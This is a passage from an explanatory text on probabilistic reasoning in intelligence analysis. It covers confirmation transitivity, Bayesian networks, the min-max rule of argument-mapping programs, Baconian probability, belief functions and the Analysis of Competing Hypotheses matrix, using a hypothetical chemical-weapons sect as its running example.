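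If E does have some further bearing on H, E can support S, and S can support H, while E does nothing for H. Yablo and Fitelson give an example in *When Confirmation Transmits*, using one card from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. If the card is the ace of spades, it must be an ace. Yet the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13, since it was 4/52 before and is 2/26 now.

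An analyst who learns that a card is black, and carries only the new probability of the ace of spades (1/26) up the tree, will miscalculate the probability that the card is an ace. Before she learns the colour, a card that isn't the ace of spades has a 3/51 probability of being an ace. If she keeps that figure, she gets 1/26 + 25/26 × 3/51, or 9.5%. But the colour also rules out the two red aces, so the figure should drop to 1/25, which gives the correct answer of 7.7%.

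Yablo and Fitelson construct a much worse case, in which evidence raises the probability of S from 1% to 50% and lowers that of H from 99% to 50%, even though S guarantees H. They prove that when S guarantees H, the change in the probability of H equals the change in the probability of S minus the change in the probability of "if H is true, then S is". Learning that a card is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades by 1/52. It raises the probability of "if this is an ace, it is the ace of spades" by the same amount, so the probability that the card is an ace does not change.

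This can easily happen with alternatives, since each one guarantees the hypothesis above it. Suppose the analyst thinks it 13% likely that Hakka has made chemical weapons and 4% likely that somebody sold them to the sect, a total of 17%. She then learns that the sect has been looking for a seller. A purchase now seems more likely, say 8%. But a sect that could make its own weapons would have little reason to shop for them, so she lowers the probability that Hakka made them to 5%. The total falls to 13%. The report belongs under the purchase box as support, but it is evidence against the top hypothesis. Yablo and Fitelson take a useful check from Kotzen: if the evidence makes S more probable than H was beforehand, H must have risen too.

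Without some assumption about E, the two links of a chain establish nothing at all. *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (2015) shows that P(H | S) and P(S | E) are compatible with any value of P(H | E) from 0 to 1. Penguins are birds and most birds fly, but penguins don't. The paper then adds one more quantity, t, which is the probability of E given that at least one of E and S is true. The lowest possible value of P(H | E) is

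P(H | S) × P(S | E) − [1 − P(H | S)] × (1 − t) / t

or zero if this is negative. With both links at 90% and t at 0.5, H is at least 71% likely. With t at 0.1, the formula gives no floor. If E turns up in only a few of the cases where S is true, what usually follows from S may not follow in those few.

### The figures must agree with the starting probability

Analysts often have a view about the top hypothesis before they assess the rest of the tree, and that view may conflict with the probabilities they assign lower down. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking that the top hypothesis, H, is 20% likely and that a sub-hypothesis, S, is 50% likely. She also thinks that H is 60% likely if S is true and 10% likely if S is false. The last three figures imply that H is 35% likely, not 20%.

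The contradiction matters as soon as evidence arrives. If a report lowers the probability of S from 50% to 30%, the formula gives H a probability of 25%. H appears to have become more likely, even though the only new evidence is against S, which supports H.

Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, met this problem when they wanted a computer to reason from experts' judgments. They observed that collections of subjective statements are usually inconsistent, and that the method has to allow for it. Their approach went into PROSPECTOR, an *expert system*, meaning a program that applies specialists' rules, in this case to mineral exploration. PROSPECTOR keeps the expert's starting figure for H as a fixed point and draws a straight line from it to each extreme. If P′(S) is the new probability of S, the new probability of H is

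P(H | not-S) + [P(H) − P(H | not-S)] × P′(S) / P(S), when S has become less likely

P(H) + [P(H | S) − P(H)] × [P′(S) − P(S)] / [1 − P(S)], when S has become more likely

With the analyst's inconsistent figures, the two methods compare as follows.

| New probability of S | H by the averaging formula | H by PROSPECTOR's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% (no news) | 35% | 20% |
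| 70% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

PROSPECTOR's answers at least move in the right direction. But the line bends at the starting point only because one of the four figures is wrong, and the program can't identify which one. An analyst can look for the mistake. For example, if she decides that S was only 20% likely to begin with, all four figures agree.

Several studies of such systems from the 1980s are now online under the date 2013. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) tested PROSPECTOR's rules on artificial networks, each with two items of evidence and one conclusion. They gave the program correct probabilities, so any error came from its rules and not from human judgment. They generated 800 networks and discarded those whose patterns the program couldn't represent, such as two items that each support the conclusion but together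 count against it. This left 139 networks, on which the average error was 1.4 percentage points when the two items were independent and 2.2 points when they were not.

However, the error was smallest when the evidence hardly mattered and grew as the evidence became stronger. In an example resembling real mineral exploration, where the evidence and the conclusion were both rare and strongly connected, the program was badly wrong over a wide range. Real users may do even worse. In *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) had people learn a simple invented subject and then build an expert system by one of six methods. Systems that used the rules of PROSPECTOR, or those of a similar program called EMYCIN, were significantly less accurate on some kinds of problem.

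*Probability Judgement in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) traces the difficulty to the fact that a programmer can add or remove a rule without touching the others, whereas each new probability has to fit those already there. The same conflict arises in an argument map. An analyst can add a box in a few seconds, but if the box has a number, she may have to revise the numbers around it.

### No item may count twice

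Suppose the analyst puts the informant's report of guards under two different boxes, one about the sect's secrecy and one about its storage, and each box passes a likelihood ratio of 3 up to the top. The probability of the top hypothesis then rises from 20% to 69%. The ratio of 3 should be applied only once, because both boxes rely on the same report, and the correct probability is 43%.

Ben-Bassat (2013), in *Taxonomy, Structure and Implementation of Evidential Reasoning Models*, warns against compounding redundant information like this. He recommends integrating each new finding with the old ones instead of just adding it to them. An analyst can easily find exact repeats by listing the source of every bottom box and looking for duplicates. It is harder to notice that two people who gave separate reports both heard the story from a third.

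When the sub-hypotheses are requirements that must all be true, a shared source has the opposite effect. Suppose one informant says that Hakka has both the expertise and the materials, and the analyst thinks it 70% likely that he is truthful. Assume for simplicity that if he is lying, the sect has neither. Each claim then has a probability of 70%, and multiplying the two gives 49%. But both claims are true whenever he is truthful, so the right answer is 70%. An analyst who finds a shared source therefore can't assume that her total is too high.

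### When a tree has to become a network

In a tree, each box has only one line going up. This is not enough when one informant's honesty affects several reports, or when one event explains several observations. The analyst then needs a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which a box may have several arrows coming in and several going out, as long as following the arrows never leads back to the same box. Each box has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the boxes that point to it. The probability of any one combination of states across all the boxes is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

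Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005), in *Extending Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis*, point out that a diagram with only hypotheses and evidence can't show that two items of evidence are connected even when the hypothesis is known. They consider this particularly serious for rumours and deception. They propose putting intermediate boxes between the hypotheses and the evidence. For two reports from one informant, the extra box could be "the informant is honest", with an arrow to each report. For the guards and the closed doors at Hakka's premises, it would be last year's burglary.

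Suppose the Hakka sect has chemical weapons with probability 0.2 and, independently, has recently had a burglary with probability 0.1. Either could lead it to post guards. If the analyst knows for certain that there are guards, the two claims can become dependent.

| Weapons? | Burglary? | Probability beforehand | Probability of guards | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
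| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| No | No | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.072 |

The last column adds up to 0.271, of which the two rows with weapons contribute 0.127. The guards therefore raise the probability of weapons from 20% to 47% and the probability of a burglary from 10% to 34%.

Now the analyst finds a police record of the burglary. Only the rows with a burglary remain, and the probability of weapons falls to 0.019 / 0.091, or 21%, close to its initial value. This is called *explaining away*. If the police instead confirm that there was no burglary, the probability rises to 0.108 / 0.180, or 60%. The police record affects the probability of weapons only once the guards have been seen. A tree could show the burglary as an objection to the inference from the guards, but the analyst would have to work out its effect herself, and again for every other observation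 the burglary might explain.

People find this difficult. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) gives the example of a wet lawn, which a sprinkler or rain could have caused. If either is enough by itself, learning that it rained should return the probability that the sprinkler was on to its value before the lawn was seen to be wet. The same research team found in experiments that people have trouble making this adjustment. Their program BARD helps analysts build a network and then does the arithmetic. The team compares using it to using a calculator, since the answer is only as good as the beliefs that people enter.

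An analyst can't make a network just by writing numbers on the lines of her map, because those lines run up from evidence to hypothesis, whereas arrows in a network usually run from causes to effects. Ben-Bassat found that people mostly find it easier to supply probabilities in the causal direction, such as the probability of a symptom given a disease. Schum drew his arrows from evidence to hypothesis and recalled that colleagues often chided him for it. He pointed out that Bayes' rule works just as well where one fact is relevant to another without causing it.

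The tables also grow quickly. A box with three yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs eight probabilities. The Hakka calculation needed only two because it treated every sect that lacks something as equally unlikely to develop weapons.

Schum also complained that network programs hide their calculations, which defeats much of the purpose of a map. After he and Kadane had charted the Sacco and Vanzetti evidence, they wrote out likelihood ratios where the reasoning was fairly simple and used a network program only where the formulas became unmanageable. This approach seems sensible for intelligence analysts too.

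### Which figures matter, and what to find out next

Sensitivity analysis is as useful for a whole tree as for Pelser's testimony. The table below shows how the probability of development, which is 27% in the independent version of the Hakka tree, changes when one input at a time moves by 20 percentage points. One input starts at 2%, so it can fall only to zero.

| Input | Original value | Development if 20 points lower | Development if 20 points higher |
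|---|---|---|---|
| Has the expertise | 65% | 19% | 34% |
| Has the materials | 75% | 20% | 33% |
| Has the funds | 65% | 19% | 34% |
| Develops weapons if it has all three | 80% | 20% | 33% |
| Develops weapons if it lacks any of them | 2% | 25% | 40% |

The last row produces the biggest rise, and most maps don't record its figure. A 20-point increase in that figure is large, but an analyst who suspected that the sect had a foreign sponsor might well make it. Dropping the independence assumption had a similar effect, raising the answer to 39%.

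To decide what to investigate, she also has to consider how likely each finding is. Suppose she could settle for certain whether the sect has the expertise. There is a 0.65 probability that it does, which would raise the probability of development to 40%, and a 0.35 probability that it doesn't, which would lower it to 2%. The average of these results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 27%, because she can't expect in advance that the finding will move her estimate in a particular direction. The average size of the change is 17 points, compared with 12 points for the same calculation on the materials. Although the materials box is the only one with no evidence under it, she would learn more by investigating the expertise or the funds, because she is less sure of them.

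Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, proposes a measure of the value of information for a different kind of diagram, in which arguments attack one another and an argument stands if no standing argument attacks it. He counts information as valuable if it changes the conclusion in either direction. Many other measures reward whatever most reduces uncertainty, and he worries that these encourage analysts to firm up the hypothesis they already favour.

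Robinson's example is the tanker *Aegean II*, which armed men boarded off Somalia in August 2020. The rival hypotheses are that the men were pirates and that they were local police. There is evidence that the men wore police uniforms, and local media reported that police had seized the ship. Robinson gives each of these items a probability of 0.65, and either one would rule out pirates. The area's history of piracy is certain, but has only a 50% chance of ruling out police. On these figures, the pirate hypothesis stands with probability 0.06 and the police hypothesis with 0.44. He then finds that a doubtful new argument against the police hypothesis would change the result nearly four times as much as an equally doubtful argument against the media report.

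The port authority later reported that nobody had hijacked the ship and that police had gone aboard to inspect it. The two probabilities add up to only 50% because neither hypothesis survives in the other half of cases. They are the chances that each hypothesis survives the attacks shown on the diagram, not the chances that it is true. Robinson chose the probabilities arbitrarily for the demonstration. He also treats the items of evidence as independent, though he admits that real evidence may not be. Here, a journalist may well have heard about the police from somebody who saw the uniforms. His measure scores one particular finding, but an analyst who sends people to look doesn't know what they will find, so she needs an average over the possible findings, like the one for Hakka's expertise.

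Robinson says that the analyst must then weigh the value against the cost and the risk to the people collecting the information. It also matters whether the finding could change a decision. If a minister would act only when development was at least 45% likely, confirming the expertise would not change the decision by itself, because it would bring the probability to only 40%.

### Single figures or ranges

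Johansson's main complaint about probabilities on maps is that a figure such as 27% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. One remedy is to put ranges in the boxes. If the analyst uses the verbal bands of Boicu and colleagues, with "likely" (55–70%) for the expertise and the funds and "more than likely" (70–80%) for the materials, the probability of development comes out between 19% and 33%. This fairly modest range still assumes that the requirements are independent. If she goes back to her single figures but assumes nothing about how the requirements are connected, the probability that the sect has all three is anywhere from 5% to 65%, and the probability that it develops weapons is between 6% and 53%. The second range better reflects what she knows, but it is too wide to be much use to a policymaker.

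A map by itself can yield probability ranges, but only under strong assumptions. *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) examines one such set of rules. A claim must be at least as probable as any argument that supports it, and no more probable than the chance that an attacking argument is false. With a supporting argument at 30% and an attacking one at 40%, the claim must lie between 30% and 60%. These rules don't suit evidence that falls short of proof. If it is 90% likely that Hakka has a chemistry graduate, the rules would make it at least 90% likely that the sect has the expertise, and a rating of relevance is supposed to prevent that jump.

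The BARD team favours intervals or whole distributions where experts or data disagree, and its program includes ways to collect them. But the problems in the team's main experiment supplied exact probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether people reason better with vague ones.

Single figures are more useful for the calculation, because the analyst can trace a surprising answer back to the input that caused it, but they are a poor way to report the result. For Hakka, she could calculate with single figures, vary the doubtful ones, and write that development is between 20% and 40% likely, depending mainly on whether a sect with the expertise would also find the materials and the money. A reader who knows something about how such sects recruit and raise funds could then argue with her.

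## Carrying strength up the tree by minimum and maximum

Following the rules of probability requires many figures, and most maps have no place for some of them. Gheorghe Tecuci, Mihai Boicu, Dorin Marcu and David Schum wanted something simpler for the programs they built at George Mason University, so they adopted the *min-max rule*. Under this rule, a joint requirement is as strong as its weakest part, and alternative lines of support are as strong as the best of them. Their program Cogent uses this rule.

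### How the programs calculate

The analyst chooses every rating from a scale of seven grades, each with a percentage band.

| Grade | Band |
|---|---|
| certain | 100% |
| almost certain | 95–99% |
| very likely | 80–95% |
| more than likely | 70–80% |
| likely | 55–70% |
| barely likely | 50–55% |
| lacking support | 0–50% |

The program then works up the tree by three rules:

1. The inferential force of an item is the smaller of its credibility and its relevance. Boicu and colleagues reason that a report nobody believes won't persuade anyone, however relevant it is, and that a believable report is no use if it has no bearing on the claim.
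2. If an argument has several premises that must all be true, the program takes the smallest of their grades. It compares this with the relevance of the argument and again keeps the smaller.
3. If several items or arguments support the same claim, the claim gets the largest of their forces.

Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2013) defend the maximum in *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS*. They argue that one item of evidence is enough to make us believe a hypothesis if it is both very relevant and very believable. TIACRITIS was an earlier program from the same group, with five grades and no percentages.

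Evidence against a claim counts as evidence for its negation. The program grades the negation by the same rules and then makes what its designers call an "on balance" judgment. In the TIACRITIS example, the favouring evidence makes a hypothesis "almost certain", the opposing evidence makes its negation "likely", and the result is "very likely". *Argument Mapper* describes a lookup table for this step, where "very high" support against "very low" opposition becomes "high". In both programs, opposition of the lowest grade lowers the claim's grade by one step.

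Probability theory would give roughly the same result in the TIACRITIS case. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds, the favouring evidence alone would make the hypothesis 97% likely, and the opposing evidence alone would make it 37.5% likely. If the two sets are conditionally independent, together they make the hypothesis about 95% likely, on the border between "very likely" and "almost certain".

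### The Hakka tree again

Under the probability rules, the requirements for developing chemical weapons had probabilities of 0.65 for expertise, 0.75 for materials and 0.65 for funds, and a sect that had all three would develop the weapons with probability 0.8. In Cogent, this 0.8 is the relevance of the argument. The program would take the smallest of the three requirements, 0.65, and then the smaller of that and the relevance, which is still 0.65. It is therefore "likely" that Hakka develops chemical weapons. The probability rules gave 0.27, which is "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

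Most of the gap comes from the three requirements. Hakka can't have the expertise, the materials and the funds without having the funds, so the probability of having all three can't be higher than 0.65, the probability of having the funds. The minimum is therefore an upper bound on the probability of a joint requirement. The probability reaches that bound only if Hakka has the expertise exactly when it has the funds, and always has the materials when it has both.

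| | Min-max rule | Probability, independent requirements | Probability, requirements as closely linked as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakka has all three | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Hakka develops weapons | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The bottom right figure is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0.35, since a sect that lacks at least one requirement still has a 2% chance of developing weapons. So even if the requirements are as closely linked as possible, the analyst's inputs allow a probability of at most 53%, which is lower than the program's 65%.

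The mistake comes from taking the smaller of a probability and a relevance. If a claim is 65% likely, and the hypothesis above it is true in 80% of the cases where the claim is, then both are true in 52% of cases, not 65%. The minimum can also be too low. Suppose a sub-hypothesis is 30% likely and has a relevance of 65%, but the hypothesis is 50% likely even if the sub-hypothesis is false. Cogent would give a force of 30%, while the probability of the hypothesis is 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or about 55%.

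The maximum has the opposite bias. "Hakka made the weapons or bought them" must be at least as probable as either alternative alone, so the larger of the two probabilities is only a lower bound. If there is a 13% chance that the sect made the weapons and a 4% chance that it bought them, and it can't have done both, the chance that it did one or the other is 17%, but the maximum is 13%.

### What the shortcut costs

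Tecuci and colleagues illustrate the minimum with a foreign informant, Wallflower, who speaks no English. A case officer named Bob records his report, Husam translates it, and Marsha edits the translation and sends it to Clyde, the analyst. Clyde can rely on the text only if Wallflower is believable and Bob's recording, Husam's translation, Marsha's editing and her transmission are all sound. If these five requirements are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the minimum is 0.8, so the text gets the same grade as if Clyde had heard Wallflower directly. The product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

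A chain of fifty links, each at 0.8, would also score 0.8. This is close to the fault that the Senate inquiry called layering, because each step adds doubt that the final score doesn't reflect.

The minimum also depends only on the weakest requirement. If the analyst proves that Hakka has the expertise, the program's grade for development stays at "likely" because the funds are still "likely", even though the probability of development rises from 27% to 40%. An analyst who used the program to decide what to investigate would conclude that neither expertise nor funds was worth checking unless she could settle both.

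In return, the rule avoids the multiple-stage fallacy. If the analyst rates every requirement at 95%, the minimum stays at 95% however finely she divides the claim. This is true whether she has invented the stages or listed real ones that should lower the claim's rating.

The maximum ignores the extra support that independent reports give when they agree. Suppose the analyst starts from even odds and receives five conditionally independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. One report makes the hypothesis 67% likely, and all five make it 97% likely, or "almost certain". The min-max rule rates it "likely" in both cases. But if the five reports all repeat one rumour, "likely" is the right answer, and multiplying the ratios would make the analyst far too confident. The maximum avoids this double counting because it takes the strongest report instead of combining them.

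Even if the grades are only ordinal, the program can put hypotheses in the wrong order. If one hypothesis has five independent requirements at 0.8, a rival has one requirement at 0.7, and meeting the requirements is enough to prove each hypothesis, the program ranks the first ahead, 0.8 to 0.7. Their probabilities are 0.33 and 0.7. More generally, the rule favours elaborate hypotheses over simple ones and underrates any hypothesis whose support consists of many modest, separate pieces.

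The George Mason group partly remedies this in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* with a "combined indicator", which lets the analyst rate the relevance of several indicators taken together. For example, a source's competence, honesty and accuracy together have a relevance of "certain" to whether we should believe him, competence and honesty "likely", and honesty alone only "barely likely". For each combination, the program takes the minimum of the relevance and the indicators' strengths, and then it takes the maximum over all the combinations. Suppose the source's competence is "very likely", his honesty "almost certain" and his accuracy "barely likely". All three together give "barely likely" because accuracy is weak, but competence and honesty give "likely", which is the result.

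This allows modest indicators to add up, but somebody has to rate every combination. Three indicators have 7 combinations and ten have 1,023. *Argument Mapper* has a cruder solution, which is to let the analyst override the computed grade, for example by lowering it when all her strong evidence comes from one source. That is sensible, but the grade is then her own unaided judgment again.

### Cohen's argument for Baconian probability

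The designers knew that their rule breaks the laws of ordinary probability. They took it from two other systems that use minimum and maximum. One is fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed for vague descriptions, such as "tall", that apply in degrees. The other is *Baconian probability*, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) as the kind of probability that people use when they weigh evidence. Cohen named it after Francis Bacon, who thought that scientists learn more by trying to eliminate hypotheses than by collecting favourable cases.

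The argument starts from the idea that support for a claim grows with the number of relevant tests it has passed. Suppose an informant's claims commonly turn out to be false in five ways, which the analyst ranks by importance. If his claim survives her checks for the first three, it has a grade of 3 out of 5. A claim at grade 4 has more support than one at grade 2, but not twice as much.

A Bayesian would object that tests differ in how much they prove. Ten tests with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 multiply the odds by only about 2.6, while a single test with a ratio of 10 multiplies them by 10. Ranking the tests by importance helps, but a ranking doesn't measure how much weaker the second test is than the first. It is also unclear when a wider range of tests gives stronger support. Many philosophers have the intuition that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence.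 One well-known defence of this intuition is that varied evidence eliminates more rival hypotheses, but according to *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, that defence works only within a fairly narrow domain.

Lacking evidence for a claim differs from having evidence against it. In ordinary probability, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, so low support for one means high support for the other. In a Baconian system, both can have zero support, which means only that the evidence so far supports neither. Tecuci and colleagues define "no support" in this way and add that the grade may change when new evidence turns up. *Toward a Computational Theory* explains why this matters in practice. Even if the third of three hypotheses is well ahead on the evidence so far, the first may still turn out to be true because the answers to the open questions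 favour it.

Bayesians can accept the distinction without changing the arithmetic. Two analysts may both put a claim at 50%, one because she knows nothing and the other because he has found strong evidence on both sides. A single new report will usually move her estimate much further than his. She can also list the unanswered questions beside her figure. If she looked for something that ought to be there and didn't find it, the absence is evidence, with a likelihood ratio like any other. Still, readers need to know how the two analysts differ, and the 50% alone doesn't show it.

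Cohen's best-known arguments come from law. He imagines a rodeo where 499 people paid for admission but 1,000 are in the seats. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers should win their case against him. By the same reasoning they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

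His difficulty about conjunction concerns claims with several parts. If a claimant must prove two independent facts and proves each to 70%, the probability of both is 49%, so she loses even though she has proved every part of her case. Under the minimum rule, her case has a strength of 70% and she wins.

A Bayesian can defend multiplying the probabilities of two independent facts, each 70% likely, to get 49%. In 100 such cases, at least one of the facts would be false in about 51, so a court that accepted the claim because its weakest fact was 70% likely would be wrong slightly more often than right. With three such facts, it would be wrong in about 66 cases out of 100. But facts in a real dispute tend to depend on the same witnesses, which makes their joint probability higher than the product.

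The rodeo is harder, because 0.501 really is the probability that A didn't pay. Bayesians reply that a court may require more than a probability before it makes somebody pay, such as evidence about A himself, especially when the organisers could have issued tickets. If so, probability alone doesn't settle verdicts, but that is no reason to calculate it differently.

Lawyers and philosophers still disagree about such cases. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, think that anyone building a general probabilistic model of legal evidence must first deal with the conjunction, gatecrasher and corroboration problems. *Cohen on inductive probability and the law of evidence* disputes six of Cohen's legal paradoxes one by one. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend the probabilistic reasoning in two English family cases against criticism by the Court of Appeal. They argue that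 the laws of probability help a court avoid contradictions, though they don't think a Bayesian approach is necessary or sufficient for finding facts well.

These legal puzzles matter less to an intelligence analyst, because she reports how likely something is instead of giving a verdict. A minister then decides what probability is high enough to act on.

The last step leads to the minimum, because if one claim has survived three of the five tests and another has survived four, the two together have survived three. This is a reasonable measure of how thoroughly somebody has tested a pair of claims. But Co-Arg also attaches percentages to the grades. A policymaker who reads that it is "likely (55–70%)" that Hakka has chemical weapons will take that as a probability, and the probability that two claims are both true is not generally the minimum of their separate probabilities.

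The bottom of Co-Arg's scale has the same problem. A claim and its negation can both lack support in the Baconian sense, but they can't both have a probability below 50%. TIACRITIS avoided this contradiction by using only words. Tecuci and colleagues defended that choice by noting that no attempt to turn legal standards such as "beyond reasonable doubt" into numbers has succeeded.

### Separating ignorance from disbelief

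Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that still uses numbers but lets an analyst's belief in a claim and her belief in its negation add up to less than 100%. A *belief function* lets her leave the rest uncommitted.

Suppose a clerk reports that Hakka has the production materials, and the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance he is reliable. If he isn't, his report is not evidence either way. She then has a belief of 0.7 that the sect has the materials, a belief of 0 that it doesn't, and 0.3 uncommitted. The *plausibility* of a claim is 1 minus the belief in its negation, so it is 1 for having the materials and 0.3 for lacking them.

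If one witness has a 70% chance of being reliable, and a second, independent witness with a 60% chance says the same, the chance that both are unreliable is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Only this much stays uncommitted, so belief rises to 0.88, whereas taking the maximum would leave it at 0.7.

If the second witness contradicts the first, they can't both be reliable. The theory therefore discards that combination, which has probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.58. Belief in the materials is then 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48, belief in their absence is 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31, and 0.21 remains uncommitted.

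Zadeh pointed out that discarding conflict can give bad results. Suppose one source is 99% sure that Hakka made its weapons and 1% sure that it stole them, while another is 99% sure that it bought them and 1% sure that it stole them. Theft is the only answer that both allow, so the combined belief in theft is 100%. Part of the problem is the inputs, since each source completely ruled out the answer that the other thought almost certain.

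Audun Jøsang's *subjective logic* uses similar quantities in a form that is easier to turn back into a probability. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a *base rate* a, the probability the analyst would use with no evidence. The probability is b + a × u. If similar sects have the materials 20% of the time, the clerk's report alone gives 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 76%. With no report, the opinion is b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1, which gives 20%. An analyst who had studied the sect thoroughly might hold b = 0.2, d = 0.8 and u = 0, which also gives 20%, but a reader can see from the values of u that only this second opinion comes from knowledge of the sect.

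### Which purposes each rule suits

The analyst should use probability for a figure that a policymaker will read as a likelihood. Schum mostly used Bayes' rule in his studies of evidence. If the analyst can't say how her requirements are connected, she can calculate the result twice, once assuming they are independent and once assuming they are closely linked, and report the range.

The min-max rule is more useful while she is still building the tree. It needs few judgments, she can apply it in her head, and it shows her which box is weakest. In the evaluation of *Argument Mapper*, 16 experienced analysts from eight organisations built an argument about the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart, and all found the tool easy to use and understand. The questionnaire didn't measure whether their conclusions were better. The rule is also a reasonable way to combine reports when she suspects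 that they all come from one source.

Belief functions and subjective logic suit an analyst who has to combine a few sources of doubtful reliability and wants to show how much remains unknown. Their results are harder to interpret, and a reader may not know what to do with a belief of 0.48 and a plausibility of 0.69.

Baconian grades fit best with what ODNI calls confidence. *Toward a Computational Theory* recommends assessing both a hypothesis's probability and the confidence in that probability. For Hakka, the analyst could write that development is 20% to 40% likely, then add in a separate sentence, as the directive requires, that her confidence is low because she has no evidence about the materials and has only assumed the funds.

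## Comparing rival hypotheses: trees and the consistency matrix

An analyst can build and score a tree correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because a tree with one hypothesis at the top doesn't prompt her to consider the others. Suppose she enters reports of a chemistry graduate, a guarded warehouse and closed doors as support for "Hakka has chemical weapons". All three might equally fit a sect that wants such weapons but has none, or one that is afraid of burglars. Valtorta and colleagues trace this mistake to *satisficing*, or settling on one hypothesis that seems good enough. Most of the evidence for it may also fit other hypotheses that nobody has refuted.

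A likelihood ratio should protect her, because it compares the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. But the second probability depends on every other explanation for the report. If she hasn't thought of those explanations, she will probably set it too low and overrate the report as evidence.

Two common ways to compare rival hypotheses are to draw a tree for each one and to rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis in a single table.

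### A tree for each rival

Tim van Gelder calls the first method *hypothesis mapping*. The analyst starts from a question, such as who killed President Kennedy, links it to the possible answers, and then attaches evidence and arguments to each answer.

For Hakka, the question might be how far the sect has got with chemical weapons. There are three possible answers, exactly one of which must be true: it has them, it is trying to get them but has none, or it has none and isn't trying. A report that the sect is looking for a seller supports the second answer and counts heavily against the third. It also counts slightly against the first, since a sect that already had weapons would have less reason to look for a seller. So the analyst should attach the report to all three answers.

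She can easily forget to do this, because her map still looks finished if she attaches the evidence only to the second answer. Three hypotheses and twenty items of evidence make sixty pairs to consider. A map shows only the pairs she thought of, while a table also shows the ones she missed, as blank cells.

Van Gelder expects hypothesis mapping to improve people's "hit rate", but he offers no trial to support this. He regards maps and tables as complementary and thinks an expert should be able to choose between them.

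### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed the best-known table. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, or ACH, is meant to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to give it too much weight. The analyst works through eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another.
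2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. Work along each row, rating how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove items that fit all the hypotheses about equally well, because they can't help to choose between them.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
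6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

According to Visser and colleagues, the 2020 edition of Pherson and Heuer's textbook lists nine steps. The added step is to review ratings on which analysts disagree.

Here is a small matrix for Hakka, with invented ratings.

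| Evidence | Has the weapons | Trying, but has none | Not trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed its doors to visitors | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Has a chemistry graduate | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Keeps a guarded warehouse | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Is looking for a seller | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Inspectors found no weapons | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−3** | **0** | **−2** |

In step 4 the analyst removes the closed doors, since they fit every hypothesis. In step 5 she concludes that Hakka is probably trying to get weapons but has none. In step 6 she finds that this conclusion depends on the report about the seller. Without that report the totals are −2, 0 and 0, and she can't tell a sect that is trying from one that isn't. If the inspectors missed a hiding place, the totals are −1, 0 and −2. The conclusion is unchanged, but "has the weapons" moves from last place to second.

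In step 3, the analyst finishes one row before starting the next so that she has to consider every hypothesis each time she looks at an item of evidence, instead of gathering support for her favourite. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the method particularly for controversial issues, because the matrix records what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment.

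### Why adding up only the inconsistencies can mislead

Heuer ignored the positive ratings because evidence that fits a hypothesis may fit several others too. The idea resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white ones people have seen. But analysts mostly deal with particular events, and a single report rarely refutes a claim such as "Hakka has chemical weapons".

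Suppose five items of evidence have these ratings:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total of the negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

B wins, although four of the five items fit A very well and hardly any of them has much to do with B.

To compare this with the likelihood ratio, suppose that the ratings from +2 down to −2 mean that the item has a probability of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 if the hypothesis is true. Suppose also that the items are conditionally independent. The probability of all five items is then

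given A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.066

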